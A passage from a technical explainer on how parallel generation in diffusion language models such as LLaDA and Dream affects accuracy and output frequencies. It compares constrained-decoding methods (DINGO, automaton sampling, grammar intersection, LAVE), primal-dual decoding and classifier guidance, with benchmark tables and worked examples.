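In tests of LLaDA 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, the loss of accuracy under parallel generation tracked how much the output tokens depended on each other rather than how hard the task seemed. With queues of three to six people and one token per step, the model almost always succeeded at random replacement but got less than half of the replacements at a given position right. Generating more tokens per step quickly lowered accuracy on random replacement but barely changed it on replacement at a given position. Accuracy on shuffling the queue fell fastest, from nearly perfect to zero. Asked to shuffle Jack Burns, Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, the model once returned "Jessica Lopez", "Jack Burns" and "Tyler Martin". In the writing tasks, parallel steps produced errors such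 as "drinks drinks" and "an disrespectful student".

Further training removed only some of these failures. After Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5 on each queue task, its accuracy on replacing an item at a given place rose to nearly 100 per cent and stayed high when it generated several tokens per step. Accuracy on random replacement and shuffling still fell as the number of tokens per step increased, as the split between prediction error and total correlation implies.

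Samplers that adapt the number of tokens to the model's confidence did better than those with a fixed number, but no single threshold suits every task. Suppose a queue has 20 people, each name is one token, and the sampler fills every position where the most likely token has a probability above 0.9. If the task is to shuffle the queue, no name starts with a probability above 0.05 at any position, so the sampler falls back to writing one name at a time and succeeds. If the task is to replace one person at random, each position keeps its old name with probability 0.95, so the sampler writes all 20 old names at once and replaces nobody.

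To see how much better an adaptive rule could be, Kang and colleagues found the lowest threshold that still gave the best result for each example. This ideal rule was much faster than any fixed threshold at similar accuracy. It isn't a realistic target because it requires knowing which answers are right, and some of its advantage comes from luck, since it picks the best of several attempts after seeing the results. Of four newer samplers they tried, one, WINO, beat the fixed threshold throughout, but all four remained far from the ideal rule.

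A harder version of the test, with 15 people in the queue, also included commercial and autoregressive models. The two open diffusion models wrote two tokens per step, while Mercury, Inception's 2025 model, used its own settings. The table shows the percentage of valid answers.

| Model | Type | Reverse | Shuffle | Replace at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA 1.5 | diffusion | 99 | 18 | 70 |
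| Dream-7B | diffusion | 91 | 87 | 99 |
| Mercury | diffusion | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | autoregressive | 100 | 96 | 88 |
| Qwen3 4B | autoregressive | 75 | 97 | 92 |

LLaDA clearly fails at shuffling, but the other two diffusion models come close to the autoregressive models on that task and beat them at random replacement. These scores may be a poor measure of randomness. ParallelBench accepts any valid answer, so a model that always replaced the first person would score 100. Always giving the same answer would also make parallel writing easier, because there would be no dependence between the words to lose. The benchmark can therefore give a model a higher score for having the wrong frequencies.

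### Measured parallelism and order

To find out how models behave on ordinary tasks, Zhong and colleagues recorded the step at which LLaDA2-flash settled each token across their 58 benchmarks. They measured parallelism by average finalization parallelism, which is the number of tokens divided by the number of steps in which the model settled at least one token. The answer about the spare key in the first section had six tokens and took three steps, so its value is 2.

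For order, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs settled left to right − pairs settled right to left) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the spare-key answer, the sampler settled eight pairs from left to right, four from right to left and three in the same step, so τ is (8 − 4)/15, or 0.27.

The two measures that Zhong and colleagues present for separating order from parallelism do so only partly. Pairs of tokens settled in the same step add nothing to the numerator of τ but still count in its denominator. A sampler that writes six tokens strictly from left to right, two per step, therefore gets a τ of 0.8 instead of 1. They found values above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, so the order there may be even closer to left-to-right than it appears.

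LLaDA2-flash wrote more tokens per step in correct answers than in incorrect ones. On mathematics and knowledge questions, the number of tokens per step rose over the course of a correct answer but stayed flat in an incorrect one. This correlation doesn't show that parallel writing improves accuracy, because easy questions produce confident predictions, and a sampler with a confidence threshold writes more tokens per step when predictions are confident.

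High parallelism can also be a sign of failure. When the model got stuck repeating itself, it wrote five to seven times as many tokens per step as usual, with τ close to zero. A test that measured only speed would show this repetition as an improvement.

### The drift toward left-to-right writing

Diffusion models can write tokens in any order, but fast ones tend to write from left to right. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a sampler wrote its next token at the leftmost open position. This share is 1 for an autoregressive model. With confidence ranking, it was 0.73 for LLaDA-8B and 0.92 for Dream-7B. Fast-dLLM, the faster sampler mentioned earlier, raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.94. Writing in random order brought the share close to zero, but accuracy in mathematics collapsed.

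Li and colleagues attribute the drift to training data. They used an autoregressive model to compare the log-probability of each part of a text given the prompt and everything before it with its log-probability given the prompt alone. The difference was large for both web text and worked math solutions, and in the solutions it grew as the reasoning progressed. Further training on long worked solutions raised LLaDA's left-to-right share from 0.73 to 0.81, but Dream's only from 0.92 to 0.93.

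The change in LLaDA is the best evidence for this explanation, because only the training differed. Other causes are still possible. Dream started from the weights of an autoregressive model, and confidence ranking favors positions next to text already written, regardless of the training data.

Their remedy, NAP, trains the model on several independent solutions to the same problem, side by side, followed by a summary with the final answer. At each generation step, the sampler must write some tokens of every solution. The solutions don't refer to one another, so they depend little on each other and it is sensible to write them in parallel. The table compares accuracy on GSM8K for models trained on the same solutions in either the ordinary format or NAP's.

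| Tokens per step | LLaDA, ordinary | LLaDA, NAP | Dream, ordinary | Dream, NAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.5% | 84.1% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 82.6% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 63.3% | 56.9% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 56.1% | 46.5% | 60.9% |

NAP helped Dream a great deal but LLaDA only slightly, and every model still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy between one and four tokens per step. Most of Dream's gain came from the training data, since the NAP-trained model reached 57.4 per cent at four tokens per step even with ordinary confidence ranking. Part of the gain may also come from combining several attempts, because accuracy at one token per step rose from 75.4 per cent with a single solution to 83.6 with three. Li and colleagues, who used only about 100,000 training examples, call NAP a proof of concept.

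### Early decisions

Choosing the order by confidence can narrow a model's range of answers even when it writes one token at a time. A 2026 paper by Ni and colleagues, summarized by Webb and colleagues, compared confidence ranking with a fixed left-to-right order on three diffusion models. Given 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem, LLaDA solved 21.3 per cent of the problems only with the fixed order and 0.6 per cent only with confidence ranking.

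According to Li and colleagues, Ni and colleagues' explanation is that the model fills in easy tokens first and so avoids the uncertain ones where solutions branch. For example, a model might begin a program by writing "return total" at the end, because that line looks almost certain. The rest of the program then has to compute a total, even if the problem needs a different approach.

This is a frequency error, and it matters in practice because some valid solutions almost never appear. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem could miss it, because the usual solution may still be right most of the time. Dependence between tokens written together can't be the cause, so adding steps wouldn't fix the error.

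### Does writing nearly in sequence avoid the problem?

The errors described so far may matter less in practice if models mostly write from left to right anyway. Zhong and colleagues saw LLaDA2-flash write formatting and stock phrases in parallel. In these passages, the context already determines each token, so little dependence between tokens remains. A sampler that writes them in parallel and slows down for everything else can save some steps while adding little error.

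But a left-to-right order protects a text only if the sampler also writes few tokens at a time. Writing the next four words in one step is close to left-to-right, yet neighboring words are usually the ones that depend on each other most. For this reason, confidence ranking did much worse in parallel than random positions in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A model that writes one token per step avoids this problem but needs as many passes as an autoregressive model. The objection is therefore fair for slow settings, but speed is the main reason to use a diffusion model, and DiffusionGemma writes around 20 tokens per pass.

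Accuracy also doesn't fall smoothly as a model writes more tokens per step, so a test at one setting doesn't establish its accuracy at another. In the GSM8K table, LLaDA with ordinary training lost only 1.5 percentage points when it went from one token per step to two. It lost another 21 points at three tokens per step, which a developer could not have predicted from the first two results.

The ranking of models can also change with the number of tokens generated per step. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Dream with ordinary training scored 28.6 per cent and LLaDA 23.0 per cent at one token per step. At three tokens per step, Dream scored 7.3 per cent and LLaDA 15.4 per cent.

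Block length can have an equally abrupt effect. Zhong and colleagues ran LLaDA2-flash with three block lengths and a confidence threshold.

| Benchmark | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 96.4% | 96.1% | 62.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 42.1% |
| College_Math | 88.6% | 88.9% | 88.5% |

Doubling the block from 32 to 64 tokens had almost no effect on the three scores. Doubling it again to 128 ruined two of them and left the third unchanged, so results from a shorter block or a different benchmark would not have predicted the failure. The threshold determines how many tokens the sampler writes in each step, so parallel writing may not be the whole cause.

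A developer therefore has to test the exact settings that customers will use, on tasks with as much dependence between tokens as the customers' tasks. To check frequencies, the developer can use the same model as a reference, because writing one token at a time, in a fixed order and at a temperature of 1, adds no distortion to the model's predictions. The developer can run the same prompt thousands of times under this schedule and the fast one, and count how often, for example, a shuffled queue begins with each name. If the two sets of counts differ by much more than sampling noise, the fast schedule has changed the distribution. This comparison can't find errors in the model's own predictions, because they appear under both schedules.

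## Guaranteeing that an output obeys a formal rule

A developer can guarantee valid outputs by checking every finished text with a program and discarding any that fail, but this is slow if most do. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) had the masked model Dream-7B write function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. At a temperature of 1, only 4.4 per cent of its calls in one test had the required form, so a developer would need about 23 attempts for each valid call. Constrained decoding instead changes the sampler so that it writes only texts that obey the rule.

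### Automata and grammars

A finite automaton checks a text by reading it one token at a time and moving between a fixed set of states. The text is valid if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

Suppose a field must hold a valid calendar date in the form DD/MM, and each character is one token. After "3", the automaton has transitions only for "0" and "1". "30" leads to a state that permits every month except February, while "31" leads to one that permits only the seven months with 31 days. The current state is the automaton's only record of the earlier characters.

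An automaton can't check brackets nested to any depth, because it would need another state for each additional open bracket. A context-free grammar can. It is a list of replacement rules, and a text is valid if the rules can produce it from a start symbol S. Three rules cover all balanced brackets:

S → (S)  S → SS  S → nothing

For example, S becomes (S), then (SS), then ((S)(S)) and finally (()()). Programming languages need such grammars because their statements and expressions can contain one another.

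A text of limited length also has limited nesting depth, so in principle a large enough automaton could replace the grammar. But with round and square brackets, the automaton needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, and twenty open brackets have more than a million possible sequences. JSON with a fixed set of fields is easier because its nesting is also fixed.

### Where the left-to-right check breaks down

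With an autoregressive model, the sampler can check the automaton's state before each token and forbid any token that would rule out a valid text. A valid continuation therefore always remains, so the output will be valid unless it reaches the length limit before it is complete.

A diffusion model may write a token while earlier positions are still masked, so the automaton's state at that position is unknown. Writing several tokens at once adds another difficulty. Suppose the text so far is "3□/1□" and the model gives these invented probabilities for the two gaps:

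| | "0" | "1" | "2" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gap | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second gap | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The top tokens give 31/11, but November has only 30 days. Forbidding tokens at each position separately doesn't help, because "1" can be valid in the first gap (31/12) and in the second (30/11). The two gaps are an entangled group, like the two words in "Harry Wars".

The simplest remedy is to make the diffusion model write from left to right. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on C++ programs. The share of valid programs rose from 76.2 to 83.1 per cent for Dream-7B but fell from 74.2 to 66.3 per cent for LLaDA-8B. In one failed program, Dream repeated the same statement until it ran out of space. The forced order also prevents the model from filling in positions in any order, and on JSON tasks it took 65 per cent longer on average than unconstrained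 generation.

### DINGO and the most probable valid text

In *DINGO*, Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that considers all positions in a block together. They call a sampler correct if the masks left in its text can always be filled to give the beginning of some valid text, and optimal if it picks the text with the highest product of per-position probabilities among all those that meet this condition.

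Trying every combination would take too long, so DINGO uses dynamic programming. For each position i and state q, it stores only the probability of the best text of i tokens that leads to q:

W(i, q) = max [ W(i − 1, q′) · pᵢ(v) ]

The maximum covers every earlier state q′ and every token v that leads from q′ to q. The algorithm also stores the q′ and v that gave the maximum. After the last position, it picks the best state from which a valid text is still possible and follows the stored states and tokens back to the start. Positions that stay masked count as wildcards with probability 1.

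In the date example, the first gap leads to "day 30" with probability 0.4 or "day 31" with probability 0.6. From "day 30", the best second digit is "1", which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for 30/11. From "day 31", "1" is impossible and the best digit is "2", which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for 31/12. DINGO therefore writes 30/11. A sampler that filled the first gap with its most probable digit before moving to the second would have written 31/12.

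In tests on four versions of LLaDA and Dream, every DINGO output was syntactically valid, and the method added less than 0.2 seconds per text. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with letters in place of numbers, the share of correct answers rose from 17–32 per cent to 23–36 per cent. On a JSON benchmark, 100 per cent of DINGO's outputs fit the required schema, but this score does not measure whether the values in them are correct.

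On the same benchmark, Suresh and colleagues also tried a simpler sampler that went through the block position by position, forbidding invalid tokens and taking the best of the rest. With the instruction-trained version of Dream, it lowered the share of valid JSON from 85 to 30 per cent, partly because it often produced the beginning of a valid text without the end.

DINGO's definition of correctness also requires only that the output be the beginning of a valid text, so a text could in principle reach its length limit unfinished. When the model writes in several blocks, the algorithm finds the best text for each block, but the combined text may not be the best overall. Its developers call it "distribution-preserving", but it always returns the same text for a given set of probabilities, so it can't reproduce how often the model would give each of several valid answers.

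### Drawing valid texts at random

Dang and Ermon replace the search for the best text with a random draw from all the valid ones. Each valid text x gets the probability

q(x | valid) = ∏ pᵢ(xᵢ) / Z

where Z is the probability that independent draws would have produced a valid text. Invalid texts get zero.

Their sampler first works backwards through the text. For every position i and state s, it computes B(i, s), the probability that independent draws at the remaining positions would complete the text validly:

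B(i, s) = Σ pᵢ₊₁(v) · B(i + 1, next state)

The sum covers all tokens v. After the last token, B is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other state. The sampler then draws the tokens from left to right, multiplying each token's probability by the value of B for the state that token leads to.

In the date example, any second digit can complete "day 30", so B is 1. After "day 31", the digit "1" is invalid, so B is 0.5. The weights for the first gap are 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "0" and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "1". The sampler draws "0" with probability 0.57, although the model alone gave "1" the higher probability. It produces 30/11 with probability 0.20 divided by Z = 0.70, or 29 per cent of the time.

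In each step, the sampler draws a complete valid text, keeps the tokens with the highest confidence and masks the rest again. The discarded tokens are one valid way to fill the masked positions, so the kept tokens can always be completed into a valid text within the length limit.

Confidence here means the token's probability under the constrained distribution. The change matters because the constraint can make an unlikely token nearly certain. On one set of function calls in Python format, Dream scored 22.4 per cent without the constraint, 61.5 per cent with the constraint and its usual confidence ranking, and 69.7 per cent with the constraint and tokens ranked by their constrained probability.

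Going through the positions one at a time more than doubled the time per text, from 24.3 to 51.9 seconds. Dang and Ermon avoid most of this slowdown by drawing the automaton's state at the middle of the text first. Once that state is fixed, the two halves are independent, so the sampler can split both at the same time. A text of 256 tokens then needs eight rounds of halving instead of 256 sequential draws, and the overhead falls to 4 per cent.

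The table gives Dream's share of correct answers when it takes the most probable tokens and when it samples at a temperature of 1.

| Task | Top tokens, free | Top tokens, constrained | Sampled, free | Sampled, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls, JSON | 63.9% | 71.5% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Function calls, Python | 22.4% | 69.7% | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 36.4% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
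| Database queries | 52.7% | 53.0% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 39.9% | 40.2% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

The constraint helps most when the model can do the task but gets the format wrong. Without it, only 38.0 per cent of Dream's Sudoku grids had the right format and kept the given numbers, but nearly all of those were correct solutions. The score of 69.7 per cent on Python calls is close to the 70.8 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model, but well below Qwen3 8B's 80.1 per cent.

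In another task, Countdown, the model must combine three numbers to reach a target. Constrained accuracy was 100 per cent, but this is little evidence of the model's ability, because the automaton admitted only correct calculations that ended at the target.

The database queries needed an automaton with about 10,000 states, compared with about 1,000 for function calls. To keep it from growing further, Dang and Ermon let one token lead to several states at once. A query can then have several accepting paths, and the sampler multiplies the query's probability by their number. Every sampled query is still valid, but the sampling probabilities no longer match the formula above.

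### Intersecting a grammar with the possible completions

Finite automata can't express the syntax of a language such as C++ unless nesting is limited. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) therefore checks each proposed token against a grammar. The sampler tentatively inserts the token and tests whether the partial text can still be completed into a valid program.

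The partial program `int □() { □ 2; }` can be completed by filling each gap (□) with any text. A small automaton accepts exactly the resulting texts. It steps through each written fragment and loops at each gap until the next fragment begins. A valid completion exists if the grammar and the automaton both accept the same text, and here they both accept `int main() { return 2; }`.

To answer it in general, the algorithm combines the two into a new grammar. Its symbols have the form (p, A, q), meaning a piece of text of type A that takes the automaton from state p to state q. A rule A → BC in the original grammar becomes

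(p, A, r) → (p, B, q) (q, C, r)

for every possible middle state q. The algorithm then works upwards from the smallest pieces. It marks every symbol that can produce actual text, then every symbol whose parts all have marks, and so on. If it reaches the start symbol, a valid completion exists and the sampler keeps the token. If it runs out of symbols first, the model has to propose another token.

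The partial text "( □ ] □" passes the check because it can be completed as "([])". Without the first gap, "( ] □" fails because there is no room for an opening square bracket. A real C++ grammar treats each number or name as one unit instead of working with characters, so the algorithm has to allow for units that extend across a gap. If "123" and "789" are on either side of a gap, they could be two numbers or the ends of a single number.

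Sometimes the model doesn't produce an acceptable token. After 100 rejections, the sampler stops sampling and fills the gaps with a valid completion from the new grammar. The table shows results for C++, with 256 tokens generated in 32 steps.

| Model and measure | No constraint | Constraint | Constraint and automatic completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-7B, valid | 40.5% | 58.7% | 99.4% |
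| Dream-7B, passes tests | 6.6% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Dream-Coder 7B, valid | 11.0% | 19.0% | 99.2% |
| Dream-Coder 7B, passes tests | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

Automatic completion made another 80 per cent of Dream-Coder's programs valid, but only 0.3 per cent more passed their tests, because the filler obeys the grammar but has no connection to the task. Timeouts caused the few remaining invalid programs. The constraint added 30 per cent to the median running time, and individual results ranged from 19 per cent faster, when the sampler aborted early, to 190 per cent slower.

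### Lookahead-then-Verify

The grammar check assumes each gap can hold any number of tokens, although a masked model has a fixed number of positions to fill. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sampler can therefore accept a token that makes a valid output impossible. Suppose a C program contains `for (`, followed by one mask, and the model proposes `)` for the position after the mask. A `for` statement needs at least two semicolons between its brackets, which normally take two tokens. The check accepts the bracket because it assumes the semicolons will fit in the gap, and the program can then never become valid.

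Their own method, LAVE, uses the model's predictions for the masked positions to test each proposal:

1. The model proposes a token for one masked position.
2. The sampler temporarily fills every mask to the left of the last written token, drawing from the per-position distributions. It does this ten times.
3. A standard parser, a program that checks text against a grammar, tests whether any of the ten results is the beginning of a valid text.
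4. If one is, the sampler keeps the proposed token and masks the temporary ones again. Otherwise, the model proposes a different token.

After five failures in a row, the sampler replaces the start of the text with the last version that passed. If that version is already in place, the sampler adds one token that the parser permits.

An accepted token is guaranteed to have a valid completion, but a rejected token may also have one that all ten attempts missed. To measure how often the search fails, Zhang and colleagues hid about a fifth of the tokens at the start of correct C++ programs. Within ten attempts, the search found a valid filling for 98.1 per cent of the texts with Dream and 97.3 per cent with LLaDA. The search would presumably fail more often early in generation, when most positions are still masked.

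The table compares the methods on Dream-7B with 128 steps for 256 tokens.

| Method | JSON, valid | JSON, correct | C++, valid | C++, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 86.8% | 49.8% | 76.2% | 25.6% |
| Forced left to right | 96.8% | 52.9% | 83.1% | 26.5% |
| Grammar intersection | 94.9% | 51.5% | 87.6% | 29.1% |
| LAVE | 99.0% | 54.4% | 96.0% | 33.5% |

Grammar intersection falls short here of the 99.4 per cent that Mündler and colleagues report for C++, possibly because this comparison left out their automatic completion. In one of its failed programs, generation stalled with a single mask left where the syntax needed several tokens.

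LAVE doesn't reach 100 per cent validity because its guarantee doesn't account for the length limit. Every invalid text in the experiments had used all 256 tokens, often by repeating spaces or line breaks. Only 91 to 93 per cent of Java programs, which tend to be longer, were valid. Anyone using LAVE therefore still needs to check for unfinished texts.

Zhang and colleagues' description of the extra running time as negligible is true for JSON, where it averaged 3 per cent over four models, but not for C++, where their figures work out at about 28 per cent.

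All of these methods need the model's per-position probabilities, so customers of a closed model can't add them. Their developers tested them only on masked models, and the results may not carry over to a uniform-state model such as DiffusionGemma.

### Primal-dual decoding, a soft alternative

Some requirements concern a total over the whole text, such as a minimum number of words on a topic. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Tomasi, Moor and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes such a requirement likely to hold but does not guarantee it. In one test, a small model wrote 256-token children's stories that each had to contain at least ten tokens related to the ocean.

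At every step, the sampler changes the probability of each token v:

new probability of v ∝ p(v) · e^(λ·b(v))

Here b(v) is the token's contribution to the total, which is 1 for an ocean token and 0 for any other, and λ sets the strength of the push. The sampler adjusts λ as the story grows:

λ = λ₀ · e^(−η·g)

where λ₀ is the starting value, η controls how strongly the sampler reacts, and g is the current total minus the total it should have reached by now. Halfway through the story, there should be five ocean tokens. If there are only two, g is −3, and with η = 0.5 the push is about 4.5 times as strong as at the start. It weakens again once the story catches up.

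Tomasi and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at most on the order of

(1/η) · log [ (η + 1) / (b_max − R/L) ]

where b_max is the largest contribution of any token, R the required total and L the length. A larger η lowers this bound but may pull the text further from what the model would have written. The bound applies to the average over many outputs and leaves a constant unspecified, so it can't tell a developer how many stories will fall short.

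With the method, 92.1 per cent of the stories met the target, compared with 0.5 per cent without it and 81.9 per cent with a fixed push. It took only 3 per cent more time than unconstrained sampling. The method was less successful with molecules, raising the share above a certain weight from 29.4 to 48.5 per cent. For music playlists, it raised the share of tracks in the requested genre from 1.1 to 9.3 per cent. Tomasi and colleagues recommend also checking the finished output wherever a requirement is strict.

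An automaton with 11 states can count ocean tokens up to ten, so Dang and Ermon's sampler could guarantee that every story meets the ocean requirement without a soft method. The soft method is better suited to the playlists, where each token stands for a group of similar tracks. Only some of those tracks belong to the requested genre, so no rule about tokens could guarantee the genre of the tracks.

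### Valid texts in the wrong proportions

A guarantee of validity doesn't extend to frequencies. Suppose a rule permits only "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars", whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Independent draws produce them with probabilities 0.49 and 0.09, so Z is 0.58. Dang and Ermon's method divides both by Z:

| Answer | True probability | Constrained draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845 |
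| Star Wars | 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.58 = 0.155 |

Every answer is now a real title, but "Star Wars" appears about half as often as it should. The sampler that redrew both words until they matched had the same bias, because discarding invalid draws gives the same distribution as never producing them.

The improvement has an exact size. If the model's per-position distributions are right and the rule excludes nothing that occurs in the data, then

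error with the constraint = total correlation − log₂(1/Z)

In this example, it is 0.881 − 0.786 = 0.095 bits. The constraint removes the error due to impossible combinations but not the error due to wrong proportions.

How much error remains depends on the task. When a sampler shuffles a list of names, independent draws give every ordering the same probability, so excluding outputs with repeated names makes the frequencies exactly right. But when a name must repeat, enforcing the rule can distort the frequencies. Suppose a story's heroine should be called Anna 70 per cent of the time and Clara 30 per cent, and her name appears in five places. If the sampler fills all five at once under a rule that they must match, Anna's share becomes 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6 per cent.

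Using more steps doesn't correct this bias. Even if the sampler keeps only one word per step, it draws that word from the constrained distribution, where "Harry" has a probability of 0.845. The same schedule without the constraint would give the correct 0.7. A left-to-right check would also give 0.7, because both first words are possible. Suresh and colleagues note, citing earlier work on autoregressive models, that such checks can distort frequencies in other cases.

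Dang and Ermon's sampling is exact only for the model's prediction in a single step, which treats the positions as independent. They say that sampling exactly from everything the model could generate under the rule is intractable. DINGO's optimum has the same limitation. If the valid answers are "Harry Potter" at 0.4, "Star Wars" at 0.3 and "Clone Wars" at 0.3, multiplying the probabilities of the individual words gives 0.16, 0.18 and 0.18. DINGO would pick one of the "Wars" titles, although "Harry Potter" is the most probable answer.

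A developer can measure this bias by comparing fast and slow schedules, as in the previous section. The slow run should be unconstrained, and a program should discard the invalid texts afterwards. This is practical only if the run produces enough valid texts.

### Valid texts with the wrong content

A grammar can ensure that a database query uses only tables and columns that exist, but not that it answers the user's question. In Dang and Ermon's test, 72.2 per cent of Dream's queries were valid without a constraint. The constraint raised this to 100 per cent, but correct answers rose only from 52.7 to 53.0 per cent, so almost none of the repaired queries were right. Suresh and colleagues give toxicity as another example of a property that no formal language captures.

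For some rules, the automaton is too large to use. Dang and Ermon left Sudoku's row, column and box rules out of their automaton because including them would make it grow exponentially. An automaton could list all 288 complete 4×4 grids, but there are about 6.7 × 10²¹ complete 9×9 grids.

A constraint can also hide the damage done by parallel writing. Zhang and colleagues varied how many steps Dream-7B took to write 256 tokens of JSON. In the table, a text is correct if it matches the reference answer, and the share of texts that are valid but wrong is the valid share minus the correct share.

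| Steps | Correct, no constraint | Correct, LAVE | Valid but wrong, no constraint | Valid but wrong, LAVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.1% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 55.9% |
| 32 | 7.4% | 32.2% | 13.6% | 59.5% |
| 64 | 40.4% | 46.6% | 23.2% | 50.6% |
| 128 | 49.8% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| 256 | 54.8% | 54.8% | 42.6% | 45.2% |

With 16 steps, LAVE produced many more correct answers than unconstrained generation, but it also raised the share of answers that were valid but wrong from 6.7 to 55.9 per cent. The benchmark requires an exact match, so some of these may be acceptable answers in different words. The rest are harder to catch than broken JSON. For example, a shop's order system would reject an order with a missing bracket but accept a valid order for the wrong item.

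## Steering by reweighting the model's predictions

A classifier (a model that labels texts) can estimate the probability that a reply to a complaint is warm, a quality that no grammar can define. A developer can use this estimate for guidance or resampling. Guidance multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by the estimate before the sampler draws a token. Resampling has the model write several texts at once and replaces low-scoring texts with copies of high-scoring ones.

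### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Classifier guidance applies Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the model's probability for token x, and p(y | x) the classifier's probability that the text has property y once it contains x. Then

guided probability of x ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^γ

The strength γ sets how much the classifier affects the model's predictions. The classifier has no effect at γ = 0, the formula is Bayes' rule at γ = 1, and higher values give the classifier more weight than Bayes' rule does. Suppose the model opens a reply with "Thanks" with probability 0.25 or "Unfortunately" with probability 0.75, and the classifier estimates that these openings have a 0.8 and a 0.4 chance, respectively, of leading to a warm reply. Guidance raises the probability of "Thanks" to 0.40 at γ = 1 and to 0.73 at γ = 3.

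Classifier-free guidance replaces the classifier with a second prediction from the language model itself. Its developer trains the model on texts labelled with the property, but hides the label some of the time, so that the model learns to predict with and without it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two predictions does the classifier's job:

guided probability of x ∝ p(x | y)^γ · p(x)^(1 − γ)

Both methods came from image generation, where a guide adjusts pixel values by small amounts. Tokens can't be adjusted this way, so two papers from 2024 adapted the methods. Schiff and colleagues apply the formulas above to the probabilities at each step. Nisonoff and colleagues apply the same idea to the rates at which tokens change, as Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*. The two versions coincide when the steps are very small.

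Exact classifier guidance takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to score every possible token at every position. For a block of 256 tokens and DiffusionGemma's vocabulary, that is about 67 million evaluations per step. Schiff and colleagues estimate all the scores from one forward and one backward pass of the classifier, using a linear approximation of how its output changes when a token changes.

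### Corrections to the 2024 methods

Rojas and colleagues found that guidance also speeds up the writing, which nobody had intended. The guided probabilities in the second formula don't add up to 1 until the sampler divides them by their sum:

Z = Σ p(x | y)^γ · p(x)^(1 − γ)

In the 2024 methods, Z leaks into the rate at which masks disappear. If a token would have probability u of still being masked at some moment without the leak, that probability becomes u^Z with it. Suppose two words are equally likely without the label and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with it. At γ = 3, Z is 2.08, so a token that would have had a 50 per cent chance of still being masked halfway through has only a 24 per cent chance. In a longer text, more tokens then appear together in the early steps, when the model has the least context for them.

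Dividing by Z before calculating the rates corrects this fault and requires changing only one line of code. Samplers that commit a fixed number of tokens per step don't have the fault, because the guide doesn't affect their speed.

In the same analysis, Rojas and colleagues also argue against keeping the guidance strength constant. They show, in an exact calculation for two tokens, that strong guidance does harm while most of the text is masked and helps towards the end of generation. Developers of image models had already found by experiment that guidance works better when it is weaker early and stronger later.

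Raising the strength has a drawback in any case. *CtrlDiff* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steered a diffusion model, which writes in blocks, towards positive or negative sentiment and measured the results at four strengths. The measures included distinct triples, which are the share of three-word sequences that are not repeats, and fluency, which people rated out of 5.

| Strength γ | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct triples | Fluency |
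| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 30.6 | 0.98 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 35.2 | 0.97 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 43.9 | 0.90 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 56.7 | 0.81 | 3.89 |

Steering achieves most of its benefit by γ = 1. Raising γ from 1 to 3 adds another 6.4 percentage points of accuracy but makes the text noticeably worse.

### Where independence enters

A classifier judges a whole text, while a parallel step needs a separate score for each position. Schiff and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that the guided distribution factorizes, meaning that it is a product of per-position distributions. Huang and Tang are just as open about it. Since the model writes the positions of a block in parallel anyway, they argue, "it is reasonable to assume conditional independence among positions within a block". Their classifier's verdict on a block then becomes a product:

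p(y | block) ≈ p(y | x₁) · p(y | x₂) · … · p(y | xₙ)

In practice, both methods run the classifier on the current text with one token changed at a time. The argument for doing so is weak, because a developer who chooses to have the sampler draw tokens separately cannot also choose whether a property depends on several words at once.

The method fails even on two fair coin flips. Suppose each of two bits is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is for them to match. Whichever value either bit takes, the chance that the other matches it is one half. The guide therefore multiplies every option by the same number, which leaves the probabilities at one half at any guidance strength. A parallel step then hits the target half the time, the same as with no guide.

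The guided sampler succeeds every time if it writes one bit at a time, because once the first bit is a 1, the classifier gives a second 1 a probability of 1 and a 0 a probability of 0. An autoregressive model with the same guide would write one bit at a time automatically.

Letting the model revise its tokens may not fix the errors of parallel guidance. If a uniform-state model's two bits are currently 0 and 1, the guide raises the probability of changing each one, but changing both at once only swaps them, as happened with "Harry Wars".

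### Properties that survive separate scoring

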